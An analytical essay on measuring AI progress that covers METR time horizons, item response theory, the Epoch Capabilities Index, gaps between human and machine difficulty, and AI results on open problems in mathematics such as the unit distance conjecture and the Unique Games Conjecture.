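ErnestScribbler also accounted for uncertainty in the human times, which widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could actually be about five hours or 28. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

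The doubling time depends only on the ratios between horizons, so it doesn't change if all the human times are off by the same factor. If METR timed people who took twice as long as typical professionals, every horizon would be twice as long, but horizons would still double just as often.

An error that grows with the length of the task would be more serious. If the people who did METR's one-hour tasks were typical professionals, but those who did its 16-hour tasks were twice as fast, the long tasks would take a typical professional 32 hours. Progress from the short tasks to the long ones would then be five doublings rather than the four in METR's figures, so the true doubling time would be a fifth shorter. If instead the 16-hour figures were guesses and the tasks really took eight hours, there would be only three doublings, and the true doubling time would be a third longer.

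ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, and has asked METR for the data. Kwa reports a similar concern from Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR. Because most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, a consistent error in the estimated times could make METR misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

Only a large error in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people could explain away the acceleration, though. On version 1.1, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. Reaching Opus 4.6's 12 hours by February 2026 took almost eight doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.6 months. If the longest tasks really took people half as long as METR thinks, the doubling time would be 5.2 months. If they took a quarter as long, it would be 6.2 months, still below the original estimate of seven months. METR's estimates are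 often off by a factor of two or more, but they would all have to be far too high to erase most of the speed-up. The calculation is rough, since Opus 4.6's horizon is so uncertain and GPT-4's lies in the flat stretch.

### Tidy tasks and messy work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people who share METR's chart often imply that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. A common objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work, since they come with complete instructions, need little background knowledge, and have results that a program can check.

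Kwa and colleagues looked for this effect in their original study. They scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether a task was novel, had limited resources or took place in a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but they improved at similar rates on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks. This suggests that tidiness inflates the horizons more than it distorts the trend. However, the study was designed to detect only large differences, and a program scored even METR's messier tasks.

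How long a task takes a person depends heavily on background knowledge. Kwa and colleagues tested models on a few real changes to METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make these changes as the people who maintained the code. The models' results fitted their time horizons when task length was measured by the contractors' times, but not when it was measured by the maintainers'. A task that takes METR's timed professionals five hours might therefore take someone who knows the code well between 17 minutes and an hour. A company estimating which of its own engineers' tasks a model could take over should expect a much shorter horizon than METR's.

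Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google about AI use inside those companies to argue that the gap is far larger. Naam puts the best models' 80% horizon in September at 26.7 hours if METR's trend held. That is 133 times OpenAI's own figure for its internal work, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes.

Part of this gap may come from the extrapolation, because Naam inferred the 26.7 hours from a separate index of AI ability. But even if the true horizon were a fifth as long, about 5.3 hours, it would still be 27 times the internal figure.

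Some of the remaining gap could come from impossible requests, an objection Naam discusses. METR made sure a person had completed each task in its original suite at least once, but some real requests may be impossible. If 15% of them were, a model would need to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Even so, a 27-fold gap is too large to dismiss, and other evidence suggests that benchmark results overstate performance at work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met its standard for employees.

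METR accepts much of the objection. Kwa points out that developers can train models on any task that a program can grade, so a benchmark made of such tasks will tend to overestimate performance on other tasks. Kwa also warns that a 50% horizon of a given length doesn't mean people can hand all shorter tasks to the model. Some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. A model that needs help half as often may also fail in more complicated ways, so each failure takes longer to fix.

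The horizon can also underestimate what models can do. Cotra notes that by early 2026, AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than the agents' measured horizons would have suggested. These projects had extremely precise specifications, even more precise than those of METR's tasks. A single horizon can't measure how well models handle both this kind of work and the vague requests common in ordinary jobs.

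### Long projects as many short tasks

Cotra questions whether the time horizon still makes sense for projects that take weeks or more, because longer projects are easier to divide among people. An hour of debugging is nearly impossible to split, since each step depends on everything before it. One person will probably be the fastest at writing a simple browser game, which takes about a day, because the parts constantly affect one another. A month-long project is easier to divide, and may even benefit from a written plan and separate assignments. People nearly always break up projects that take years of labour.

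Cotra therefore suspects that most software projects of many months are "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat", just as a hundred-question arithmetic test is a hundred half-minute tasks. A mathematician's year-long struggle with one conjecture may be an exception. If Cotra is right, an AI that can consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size, with some copies of the model planning the work and others carrying out the pieces.

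A long project still requires many pieces to go right. Suppose that it has ten pieces, that an AI has an 80% chance of completing each one, and that one failure ruins the project. The chance of success is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. If the AI can try each piece three times and reliably tell when it has succeeded, its chance of success rises to 99.2% for each piece and 92% for the project. These higher figures assume that the attempts at each piece are independent. But Nguyen and Fithian found that attempts at the same task usually all pass or all fail, so a model that fails a piece once may well keep failing it.

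Cotra has another reason to doubt that dividing up the work will fully solve the problem. People on a large project benefit from an intuitive grasp of the whole that no list of assignments completely captures. Splitting a six-month project so cleanly that workers don't need this understanding might itself take two months. But AI agents are cheaper and more patient than people, and could keep far more detailed records than any human team would. Cotra expects the approach to work for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

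METR's existing results can't show whether a model with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project independently or would need regular feedback from a manager. According to Kwa, most work that takes people months requires collaboration, but the tasks in METR's suite are all self-contained. Kwa says the question has no right answer because none of the tasks involve a continuing exchange with a person.

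Cotra reports a proposal from Cunningham to measure long projects by the calendar time a large team would need. A project that 50 people could finish in a month would count as one month, even though it takes more than four person-years of work. The year of work on a conjecture would still count as a year if extra mathematicians couldn't speed it up.

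## Why tasks that are hard for people are not always hard for machines

When Nguyen and Fithian checked METR's time horizons, they estimated how hard each task was for AI from which systems had solved it. Researchers can do the same for any benchmark that enough models have taken, without recruiting anyone. They can then compare how the tasks rank in difficulty for models with how they rank for people.

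### Difficulty from models' own results

The simplest form of item response theory is the one-parameter model, also known as the Rasch model. It gives each AI model one number for its ability, *θ*, and each question one number for its difficulty, *β*. The chance that the model answers the question correctly is

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ* − *β*))).

A model's chance of answering a question correctly depends only on the gap between its ability and the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance is 50%. Each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7, so a model one unit above the question has a 73% chance, two units above 88%, and one unit below 27%.

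Suppose model A solves 73% of a large batch of equally hard questions and 27% of a second batch. Its ability is one unit above the first batch and one unit below the second, so the second batch is two units harder. Model B solves 88% of the first batch, which makes it one unit stronger than A. The formula predicts that B will solve 50% of the second batch. If B solves 90% instead, something about those questions suits B, and a single scale of difficulty can't represent it. With real data, a computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit thousands of such results at once.

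### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Few models have taken all the same tests, and old tests saturate. Epoch AI's answer is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which treats each whole benchmark as if it were a single question. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, gives its formula as

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is a slope that determines how sharply scores rise with capability. The index covers about 200 models and 50 benchmarks, though a typical model has taken only a minority of them.

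Different tests can be placed on the same scale if some models have taken more than one of them. Suppose two tests both have a slope of 1. Model A scored 50% on the old test, which puts it level with that test. Model B scored 88% on the old test and 27% on the new one. Model C scored 73% on the new test and never took the old one. B is two units above the old test and one unit below the new one, so the new test is three units harder. C is one unit above the new test, which puts it four units above A, although A and C have no test in common.

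The slopes affect the answer. If the new test had a slope of 2, the same scores would put B half a unit below it and C half a unit above it, and C would be only three units ahead of A.

The index has no natural zero or unit. Epoch AI first gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and now gives it 150, only because it changed the scale.

### How well the two rankings match

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, fitted the one-parameter model to six sets of questions, ranging from school science to competition mathematics. They used published results for at least 4,354 language models per set. They then checked the estimates on Qwen3 models, whose results they had not used in the fitting. Accuracy fell steadily from the easiest tenth of the questions to the hardest.

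They then compared this ranking with common signs of difficulty for people, such as the number of steps in the solution. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two orders were identical, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

| Question set | Sign of human difficulty | Correlation with difficulty for models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | Length of answer | 0.56 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | Reasoning steps | 0.49 |
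| MATH | Reasoning steps | −0.08 |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | Length of answer | −0.13 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | Length of answer | −0.28 |

The first two figures are the highest that Kordi and colleagues found, and most of the others were close to zero. They conclude that different things make a question hard for models and for people. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because most of the measures capture human difficulty only indirectly. A long answer may be tedious rather than hard, and nobody counted how many people got each question wrong. The measures for the school-science questions did include experts' ratings of easy, medium or hard, but these also correlated only weakly with the models' results.

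The models' difficulty ranking helps predict how training on some questions affects performance on others. Kordi and colleagues divided a question set into tenths by difficulty and trained seven models on one tenth at a time. The training helped most on questions of similar difficulty and less as the gap widened, and sometimes it left a model worse than before.

Much better human data exist for Spelling Bee, a daily puzzle in the New York Times. Players make as many words as they can from seven letters, one of which must appear in every word, and the newspaper's website records how many of 10,000 solvers found each word. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) tested smaller models in 39 configurations on 58 of these puzzles. The correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for models ranged from 0.28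 to 0.42, with the stronger commercial models at the upper end.

So the rankings agree to some extent, but with striking exceptions. Between 83% and 91% of people found "data", "loll" and "acai", while 94% to 98% of the model configurations missed them. Nine of the 39 configurations used commercial models, so most of those nine must have missed the words too. Word length also affected the models' results far more. People found short words 1.3 times as often as long ones, while for the small models the ratio was as high as 71. The site offers players hints, which may have raised the human figures.

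Mosolova and Seddah (2026), in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, found a similar reversal in general knowledge. They gave 30 openly available models multiple-choice questions written for quiz nights and quiz shows. All 30 chose the correct diameter for the golden sphere in Auroville, a town in southern India, but only four chose the correct answer for what is on the pin worn by Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*. Random guessing among the four options would have produced seven or eight correct answers, so something must have drawn the models to a wrong option.

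A small pilot with human players suggested another difference between people and models. People did gradually worse as the questions on a topic went from beginner to expert level, while a model that did badly on a topic did about equally badly at every level. The largest models tested had 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and today's leading models may know much more about films.

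Models can also succeed where people fail. In a 2026 study of Dutch word puzzles, a model solved 72.5% of the items that people missed in all three judgments. But without the model's score on the other puzzles, we can't tell whether these items were also harder for the model. If it solved 95% of the others, for example, then they were.

Human and machine difficulty rankings agree best when the tasks differ enormously in difficulty. Across METR's whole range of tasks, from seconds to 30 hours, human time predicts difficulty for AI well, but within the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found, it predicts almost nothing. Similarly, age predicts reading ability very well across a whole school but hardly at all within one class. Most benchmarks resemble the single class because their designers choose questions of roughly one level. A developer can therefore use human difficulty to predict that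 a model which struggles with ten-minute tasks will probably fail ten-hour ones, but not to predict reliably which ten-minute tasks it will fail.

### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He attributed this paradox to evolution. Animals have been under pressure to see and move well for hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without noticing the work involved. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people find it hard because they are not very good at it.

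This explains why people misjudge how hard seeing is. It is less useful for predicting what a current model will fail at, because the programs Moravec knew followed rules that people had written, while today's models learn from huge amounts of text and images. For example, computers were unable for decades to understand ordinary speech, which people find easy, but now they can.

A selection effect also makes tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse, seem more common than they are. People don't remark on tasks that are easy for both, such as naming the capital of France, or hard for both, such as problem 6 of the 2025 olympiad, but the surprising combinations get a name. Lewis suggests that human ability looks like the natural standard only because people do the comparing, and imagines a bat scientist concluding that humans have "astonishing vision, but atrocious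 biosonar".

### Seeing and remembering

Vision is still the models' clearest weakness. In Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues traced 73% of the models' wrong answers to visual perception. They also found that more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. A model that misreads a picture starts its reasoning from the wrong facts. People also did far better than models on Zhang and colleagues' tests that require looking repeatedly.

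But the gap on short visual tasks is closing fast. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, and the best five got 96% to 98% of the exam right on a single try. The researchers built the exam from models' past mistakes, so even these scores may understate how well the models handle easy tasks in general.

GPT-6 Astra nearly completed the games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark when software preserved its hidden reasoning between steps, but it lost more than a third of its score when it could keep only its own notes. A good part of the model's difficulty was therefore in keeping track of what it had already worked out, which people playing the same games do without trying.

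### What the training data contain

The models Mosolova and Seddah tested did well in history, geography and mathematics, and worst on celebrities, music, films and news. They also did better on older periods than on recent ones. This is probably because encyclopedias and textbooks repeatedly state facts about subjects like history and geography in plain sentences, while details of films appear less systematically. When Mosolova and Seddah searched one model's public training data, about a fifth of their topics appeared fewer than 100,000 times in 6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

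How often a fact appears in writing is only loosely related to how hard it is for people to learn. Anyone who has seen the film knows what the pin looks like, and hardly anyone has read about the sphere in Auroville.

The words that models missed in Spelling Bee included "data", which is very common, so rarity can't explain the misses. None of the models used a forbidden letter in its final answers, so the rules weren't the problem either. The models failed to generate the words in the first place. Tuck and Verma suggest that models tend to produce words that look typical for a given set of letters and miss valid ones with unusual spellings. A person who tries combinations of letters one by one is less prone to this bias.

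### Answers that a program can check

Developers improve models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and software rewards the successful attempts. This works best when a program can check the answer, as it can for most coding and much of mathematics, which is why Kwa warns about benchmarks made of such tasks. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a possible example, a randomised trial in which AI tools slowed software developers down even though many of their tasks were no longer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon.

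Trends fit this explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much where answers are harder to check.

METR tested the idea more directly in November 2026 by adding tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America, models designed new tests of AI ability in one task, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, where models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". That bar must be lower than producing a test METR's staff would want to use. Models have clearly improved at this task too, but they started improving later or from further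 behind.

A model can also score low on a judgement task because the answer key is itself human opinion. METR (2026) used a collection of rated conceptual arguments to test Opus 5.5 before the model's September release. If people supplied the ratings, a model that weighs arguments differently from the raters will lose marks whether or not its view is worse. Nobody can settle such a disagreement by running a program. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

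Ease of checking is also a less precise explanation than it sounds. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt says AI agents are best suited to software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* used METR's data to test several explanations of this sort for why some tasks are unexpectedly hard for models, and found little or no support for any of them. Its author attributes this mostly to the limits of the data and the method, but also takes it as some evidence that no simple, measurable property of a task explains the pattern.

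### Three meanings of "trivial for a machine"

A task may be trivial for a machine because the machine solves it every time, solves it with little computation, or can find the answer by search or recall. Spelling Bee is trivial in all three senses for a ten-line program that searches a dictionary and keeps the words that fit. The program finds every official answer in its dictionary in less than a second, and it gets the same result each time. GPT-5-mini, working from the instructions alone, found 68%. A language model that is allowed to run code could solve the puzzle by writing such a program, so whether the task is trivial for it depends on the rules of the test.

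Reliability is the strictest of the three standards. Under the stricter rule of Humanity's First Exam, which requires 16 correct answers out of 16, the five best models averaged 86%. That is well below their single-try scores, but much higher than it would be if each try were independent. In that case, GPT-6.2 Astra's single-try score of 97.8% would imply a strict score of 0.978¹⁶, or 70%, but it scored 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63.0%, compared with an expected 23%. The failures cluster in a limited number of tasks, and the models solve most of the others every time. This is good news for someone who relies on a model if they can find out which tasks it tends to fail, but they can't learn that from a 97.8% average.

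A model can solve a task cheaply without solving it reliably. GPT-5's olympiad proofs cost about $8 each but earned only 38% of the marks. Whether such work is useful depends on whether someone can check it. If an attempt costs $1 and succeeds 30% of the time, a correct answer costs $3.33 on average, provided that a program can recognise it and the attempts are independent. Without a way to check, the buyer can't tell which answers are among the 70% that are wrong.

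A model can recall memorised answers reliably and with little computation, but this is little evidence of skill. The HumanEval programming problems that ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base had memorised were trivial for it, but its score on them did not indicate how well it would do on new problems.

### Why capability has no equal units

Saying that AI progress has doubled in speed, or that a new model is a big leap, requires a scale with equal steps, not just a correct ranking. Each step must stand for the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius stands for the same amount of warming. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps.

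A score measures how well someone does on certain questions, which is only a sign of their ability. That loose connection is good enough for ranking people. If one pupil gets six out of ten in a maths test and another gets four, the first is probably better at maths, but it would be absurd to conclude that they are 50% better.

Equal gains in a score can also differ greatly in value. An autopilot that works 99% of the time is useless, so nearly all the value comes from the last fraction of a percent. For a system that makes scientific breakthroughs, the first 1% might be worth more than the rest.

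Chess ratings have equal units in the sense that a given difference in rating always means the same odds of winning, and being good at chess is more or less the same as winning at it. The one-parameter item response model uses nearly the same mathematics, with questions in place of opponents, so its units are equal too. But those units measure success at answering test questions, so an AI model that beats another on coding tests 999 times in a thousand is not a thousand times better at programming.

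The ECI is further from equal units because its benchmarks have different slopes, so one unit of capability changes the odds of success by different amounts on different benchmarks. The index also assumes that scores on all benchmarks follow S-shaped curves that differ only in position and steepness. Without this assumption, the data establish only the order of the models. Lewis concedes that the choice of curve makes little difference overall, since the index correlates at about 0.97 with a plain ranking of the models.

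The more serious worry is that people design benchmarks to separate the models of the day, so the tests change along with the models. The ECI appears to rise faster from mid-2024, when the first reasoning models arrived. Around the same time, researchers released many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which those models were good at. These newer benchmarks have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones. Lewis suspects that the change in tests produced some of the apparent acceleration. He suggests that METR's time horizons could have the same problem, because they combine a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones that separate models more sharply. If so, the two measures don't confirm each other as independent evidence would.

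Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive. Part of it comes from WeirdML, a single benchmark with a gentle slope and the only measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration. Epoch AI's different explanation is that models take WeirdML without external tools and developers have not focused their training on that setup. It adds that it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change with much confidence. Both explanations fit the result, and following old and new models on one fixed set of tests would help decide between them. However, a test hard enough for the new models gives the old ones scores near zero.

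Lewis finds that treating hours as equal units of capability leads to strange conclusions, even though time horizons have a real zero and a familiar unit. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719, a difference of 426 minutes. By that measure, this one update would be a bigger advance than everything in the history of computing up to Opus 4.5. The same update is only 1.3 doublings, compared with more than eight doublings from one minute to Opus 4.5.

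Lewis favours the second way of counting, because the time people need seems to grow exponentially with difficulty. A doctoral student in mathematics may need an hour for an exam problem that would take an educated layperson weeks of study, but few would say the student is hundreds of times more capable. On this view, the curve in METR's chart is exponential because of how human working time grows, and the underlying progress of AI could be roughly steady. We can't tell from the numbers which description is right. But employers pay for time, so someone interested in the value of AI labour has a reason to prefer hours.

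### What survives of claims about speed

Suppose that three models, released six months apart, have time horizons of one, two and four hours. Progress is accelerating if measured in hours, because the gains are one hour and then two. It is steady if measured in doublings, and slowing if measured by the square root of the number of doublings, although all three scales rank the models in the same order.

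Claims that depend only on order and dates hold on any of these scales. Examples are "the best open model today matches the best closed model of eight months ago" and "a model reached this level two years before forecasters expected". Speeds can also be compared over the same stretch of a scale. If one company took a year to get from GPT-4's level to GPT-5's and another took six months, the second was twice as fast whatever the units. Comparisons between different stretches, however, depend on the units.

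METR's estimate for Anthropic is a claim of that kind. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR concluded capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. Part of the evidence is that Anthropic's models have been gaining points on the ECI about twice as fast. The new benchmarks of 2024 can't easily explain this, since they began to appear before nearly all of the earlier period. But the comparison assumes that a point near the top of the index represents as much progress as a point further down, so it is safer to conclude only that the models are gaining points about twice as fast.

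Lewis thinks we can still do more than rank things. People can often tell that one gap is larger than another without being able to measure either. Most would agree, for example, that the United States is much closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is. Similarly, the jump from below 1% to nearly 100% on ARC-AGI-3 was plainly large for that kind of task.

For broader questions, Lewis recommends looking at specific indicators. To judge whether AI threatens computer security, for example, someone could look at the number of incidents or the price of insurance. Economic measures are the least bad summary of AI as a whole, because a doubling of unemployment would matter to people in a way that a score of 300 on the ECI might not. But they don't closely track the other measures. While the best time horizons rose from about one hour to five, the results of METR's studies of software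 developers went from AI tools slowing them down by about 20% to speeding them up by about 20%, though the second figure has many caveats.

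## Judging difficulty when no human has solved the problem

An unsolved mathematical problem has no human baseline, because everyone who has tried it has scored zero. Item response theory can't rate its difficulty either, because when no person or model has solved an item, the results fit an impossible item just as well as one slightly too hard for the best test taker. Mathematicians instead rely on indirect signs of difficulty: how long the problem has been open, who has tried to solve it and how much effort they made, how important experts consider it, and, once someone solves it, how surprising the method is.

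Failed attempts are good evidence of difficulty only if they were serious and varied. Suppose any capable team has a 50% chance of solving a certain problem. If the teams work independently, two will both fail a quarter of the time, but ten will all fail only about once in a thousand times. If all ten try to prove a false statement, their failures are no evidence of how hard it is to disprove.

### How Epoch AI grades open problems

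The people who wrote FrontierMath's original problems knew the answers. For its separate collection of open problems, Epoch AI asked working mathematicians to propose problems that had resisted serious attempts. Epoch sorts these problems into four tiers, relying largely on the opinions of a board of three mathematicians, Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik.

| Tier | Standard |
|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | At least ten years old, and at least two independent teams have worked on it |
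| Solid result | A strong researcher in the area would be happy if this were their typical work, but few people outside the subfield would notice |
| Major advance | The typical researcher in a broad area, such as number theory, would make time to learn the outline of the solution |
| Breakthrough | The typical mathematician in any area would want to know about it |

These tiers mostly measure importance rather than difficulty. Only the lowest tier mentions past attempts, and its threshold of two teams is low. But Epoch AI assigns the tiers before anyone has seen a solution, so a solution that looks easy can't influence them. When in doubt, it chooses the lower tier, because it would be disappointing to downgrade a problem after a model had solved it.

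A program must be able to check each answer, so most of the problems ask for a specific object or algorithm. As Romik points out, a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis would have suited this format, but a proof would not. Some of the objects may not exist, and Epoch AI guesses very roughly that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution. Because a percentage score would therefore mean little, Epoch AI instead retires each problem once someone solves it.

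Epoch AI also left out problems that mathematicians agree have no solution. This saves effort, but mathematicians can be wrong, as they were about the unit distance conjecture.

### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives slightly more than *n* pairs, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, with the maximum growing no faster than *n* raised to a power that approaches 1. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + *ε*) pairs, where *ε* is a fixed number above zero. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, nine mathematicians (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) simplified the proof and commented on it individually. In their version *ε* is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is enough because any fixed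 value above zero refutes the conjecture.

The problem looked very hard beforehand. Noga Alon believes every mathematician in the field had thought about it, and Erdős offered $500 for a proof or a disproof. On 16 April, Bloom put it on a list of the top ten Erdős problems. He expected AI to make progress on at least a couple of them eventually, but not within a month.

Afterwards, the mathematicians still thought highly of the result. Timothy Gowers would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation. He had at first misheard the news and spent an evening believing that the model had proved the conjecture, which would probably have required a major new idea. He was relieved to learn that the result was a disproof, because he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky.

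Bloom lists four conditions that a human discoverer would have had to meet: spending significant time on the problem, seriously trying to disprove it, believing that Erdős's grid could be generalised to other number systems, and knowing the relevant number theory. If one good mathematician in ten met each condition, independently of the others, only one in 10,000 would meet all four.

Melanie Matchett Wood believes that if the right group of experts had looked for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the AI's. But nobody had a reason to assemble that group. Jacob Tsimerman's experience is some evidence against this view. He had briefly looked for a counterexample using similar ideas, and the approach that eventually worked had occurred to him, but it seemed too unpromising and hard to control.

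Gowers also describes a way to measure difficulty by the hints an expert would need. If the shortest sufficient set of hints takes *k* bits to write down, and the expert then needs time *t* to complete the proof, the difficulty is roughly

2^*k* + *t*.

The first term is there because an expert without the hints could try all 2^*k* possible sets, so each extra bit doubles the search. For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample. It would be worth one bit to someone who thought a proof and a disproof equally likely, and log₂(1/0.05), or about 4.3 bits, to an expert who gave the conjecture only a 5% chance of being false.

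Gowers guesses that the full set of hints would be fairly short, and quite a bit shorter than the set for Guth and Katz's 2010 proof on a related Erdős problem. He admits that this is speculation. Two experts could easily disagree about which hints are necessary, so for now the measure is mainly a way to organise their opinions.

### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is about maps that use polynomials to turn one point into another. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks space around each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first.

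In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in a casual post on X that he had used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three variables. Monash Lens quoted the post in its headline, *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. Baez (2026) explains that the counterexample is a map whose Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends three different points, including (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2), to the same point. The map therefore has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send that one point back to all three.

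Anyone can check those points by hand. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) dates its computer-checked proof to the day of the announcement.

Finding the map was far harder than checking it. Terence Tao notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. A rough count supports this. The map consists of three polynomials in three variables, and polynomials of degree up to 7 have 360 coefficients between the three of them. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be 3³⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁷², possible maps. The search would still miss the counterexample, because some of its coefficients are larger.

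The problem was therefore not necessarily easy just because its answer is short. The shortness does make the result easy to trust, and the answer is an ideal example of what Epoch AI's programs can check.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of values for *n* true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed in 1999, is the conjecture that every algorithm needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted it with an algorithm whose exponent is roughly *n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*), which falls below any fixed fraction of *n* as *n* grows.

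Researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow discussed the stronger version of the hypothesis and the Unique Games Conjecture in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), a post on his blog, Computational Complexity. He wrote that nobody could be completely confident that they were true, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them in the near future.

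Simpler refutations soon followed. OpenAI announced its result on a Monday, and by Wednesday Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), had recommended one by Ryan O'Donnell and mentioned another by Shiva Kintali. A month later, Cook (2026) reported a still simpler one in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

This suggests that the idea behind the algorithm was less complicated than the original paper, but not that it was easy to find. O'Donnell and Kintali knew the hypothesis was false, had a working algorithm to simplify, and aimed for a simple argument instead of the fastest algorithm. In Gowers's terms, they had already received the most valuable hints.

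The result also shows that a great theoretical advance may have no practical use. For a million variables, log log *n* / √(log *n*) is about 0.97, so the exponent is only about 3% smaller than *n*, ignoring constants. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

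### The Unique Games Conjecture

A unique game is a puzzle in which each variable takes one of *k* values and each rule links two variables so that the value of either determines the other. Subhash Khot conjectured that when *k* is large enough, it is NP-hard to tell puzzles in which nearly all the rules can hold at once from puzzles in which hardly any can. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture on 6 October 2026.

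Experts had disagreed about when a proof would come, and even about whether the conjecture was true. Bill Gasarch, who writes Computational Complexity with Fortnow, reviews his guesses in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026). In 2006 he expected a proof by 2011, in 2016 he expected one by 2026, and in January 2026 he thought it would take another 10 to 20 years. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, says that many of his colleagues doubted the conjecture, but that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, never did and had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her.

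Others had also been working on the problem. As rumours of an AI proof spread, three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026).

Moshkovitz's first reaction was that the proof was horribly written and relied on "a completely new bizarre code". A code here is a way of writing down an answer with enough redundancy that a few random checks will probably expose a mistake. She compared the recursive construction to the work of aliens.

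Of the four results, this one is the hardest to attribute to people looking in the wrong place. Experts had spent years trying to prove a statement that turned out to be true, and the proof used a construction none of them had thought of. But Moshkovitz still thinks there may be a proof using a more natural code. If someone finds one, the problem will look easier.

The proof also came sooner than some experts expected. In the commentary that Epoch AI published with its open problems in July, Romik predicted that for at least another year, AI's breakthroughs would mainly be counterexamples and rare objects, with fairly short proofs. Gowers's prediction in May was closer. He bet that AI would soon solve many problems that people would find hard to dismiss as easier than expected.

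### Neglect and hindsight

A problem can stay open for decades because few people have worked on it. Erdős posed many problems, of widely varying difficulty. After AI solved several of the easier ones, some people concluded that all Erdős problems were trivial and had stayed open only because nobody had tried them. Bloom wrote his top-ten list partly to correct this impression.

Experts can neglect one side of even a famous problem. According to Scientific American, they had put more effort into proving the unit distance conjecture than into disproving it. Litt suggests that a well-known problem might have a short solution that everyone has missed because the people working on it share a false belief, or because the solution needs ideas from a field they don't know. AI has an advantage in both cases, since developers can run it on whole lists of problems and it can draw on some knowledge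 of every field.

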